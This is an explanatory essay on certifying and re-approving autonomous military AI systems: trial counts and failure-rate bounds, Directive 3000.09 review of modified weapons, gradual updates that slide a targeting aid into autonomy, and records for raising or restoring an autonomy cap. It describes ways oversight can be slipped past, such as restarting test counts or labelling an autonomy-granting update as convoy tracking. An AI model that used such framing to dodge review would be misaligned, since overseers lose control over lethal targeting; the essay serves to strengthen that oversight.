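After 300 trials without a failure, the army can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 such trials, which would take 150 days at 20 trials a day.

Good systems can fail this test. A program with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Testers who see one failure need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. They should decide beforehand how to handle a failure, because a team that restarts the count until it gets a clean run will eventually pass a bad program.

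The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is one of the assumptions that agents weaken. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and the runs of each scenario always succeed or fail together. The army then has only 100 independent results, and the upper bound is about 3%, 30 times the bound for 3,000 independent trials.

The trials must also resemble real use. Three thousand flights over an empty test range are little evidence of how a system will perform over a highway where the enemy has parked decoys. Simulation can produce thousands of runs overnight, but whoever proposes raising the cap must then show that the simulated highway is realistic.

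Frequent updates limit the evidence for each version. If the developer releases a new version every month, each gets only about 600 trials at 20 a day, which supports a bound of 1 in 200. The army can combine results from several versions only if it has good reason to think that the changes did not affect the function. An agent that accumulates memories may change even between updates.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough is a separate decision. If the program redirected the drone 2,000 times a month, it would fail about twice, which the army might well accept for an unarmed camera. At the same rate, about two in 2,000 autonomous attacks would be on the wrong target. Officials would need to compare that rate with the error rate of human-approved attacks under similar conditions, which may be higher or may never have been measured.

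### When a modified weapon needs new approval

Weapons in service change often, and American policy treats retesting and senior approval separately. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires suitable tests of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the example of machine learning, which can change a system's operating state and so require new testing.

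The Department of Defense also uses a "state transition matrix", which describes how a weapon can move from one operating state to another. For the detector linked to a munition, two of these states could be "waiting for approval" and "attacking". An update that let the weapon move from waiting to attacking without an officer's consent would change the matrix, and the department says such a change "may require" new operational testing of the whole system.

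Passing those tests does not settle whether the weapon must also go back to the senior officials. That depends on what it was before the change and what it has become:

- If a change turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, the weapon needs senior review, unless it falls under an exemption such as the one for local defence.
- If officials have already approved an autonomous weapon, a modified version needs new approval when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside the scope of the earlier approval.
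- If a weapon was semi-autonomous and stays so, with no autonomous mode, it remains exempt.

The department does not define "substantially" or set a limit on the number of small changes. Suppose officials approve an autonomous weapon to search 100 square kilometres, and each of five updates enlarges the area by 20%. After the fifth, the weapon can search about 249 square kilometres. The directive compares a modified weapon with the previously approved version, so the whole increase should count. But an office that compares each update only with the one before will see a 20% change every time and may never ask for a review.

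A program that begins as decision support can take a longer route to autonomy. Suppose the vehicle detector gets these updates:

1. It marks one of the five likely launchers as its top choice.
2. It writes a complete fire order, which the officer can send to an artillery crew.
3. The officer's approval sends the order straight to a munition.
4. The officer can approve an entire convoy at once.
5. The program may add vehicles that join the convoy after the approval.

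The first two updates probably leave the program as decision support. The third makes it part of a semi-autonomous weapon if the officer controls the choice of target. The weapon can remain semi-autonomous after the fourth, since a particular convoy is a "specific target group". After the fifth, the program attacks vehicles that no officer has selected. On the better reading, the weapon is now autonomous and needs senior approval, however little code has changed. A developer could still describe the update as improved convoy tracking, and officials who accepted that description would treat the weapon as exempt from that approval.

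Agents can also change without an update, like the one that remembers its own guesses. Richard and colleagues discuss several remedies from other fields. A military could keep a frozen copy of the system it certified, run it on a sample of real inputs and measure how far the fielded system's behaviour has moved from it. A measured change could trigger a new review, even if the software version is the same. US medical device regulators let manufacturers agree in advance on a limited range of changes. A military version could list which updates may go ahead, what tests they need and which must go back to senior officials. Nobody has yet established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a review.

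### Who signs, and what they record

Who can raise a cap depends on what the program would be allowed to do. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the camera drone would not need senior approval under it. The service or command that runs the drone could authorise the change under its own procedures. If a weapon becomes autonomous and has no exemption, the senior officials who review such weapons decide, unless the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver. A field commander can choose to use less autonomy than a weapon's approval allows, but not more.

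Offices unsure which rule applies can consult the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, whose members include lawyers, testers, and policy and AI officials. When a service or agency asks, the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval. An office that wrongly considers its latest update minor may never ask, so it would be safer to send the group every change that affects how a weapon chooses targets or waits for an operator's consent.

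The people who test a system should not be the ones who decide to field it. Richard and colleagues assign that decision to an authority that is usually outside the testing organisation and that also weighs military need, cost and schedule. It may reasonably accept weaker evidence in an emergency, but it should record that it did so, or later readers will think the evidence was stronger than it was. Suppliers can provide test data, but they should not give the approval because they have an interest in the result.

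The department already requires officials to document exemptions from senior review. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the senior officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. A useful record of a raised cap would go further and contain:

- the function, the scale, and the old and new permissions;
- the exact software version, connected tools and any stored memory;
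- the claim, the number of trials and failures, and the argument that the trials resemble real use;
- a comparison with the last version that someone with authority approved;
- the name of the person who approved the change, along with any objections;
- an expiry date, the events that would end the permission sooner, and the name of the person watching for them.

For the camera drone, the permission might expire after six months, or sooner if the developer replaces the image model, the first snow falls or the drone leaves its area twice. The army would then have to make the case for it again or return the drone to making recommendations.

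Restoring the cap should be much easier than raising it. Zheng and colleagues note that an organisation can move a system from A3 back to A2 without reassessing its capabilities. The operator on duty should be able to do the same with the camera drone immediately and explain why afterwards.
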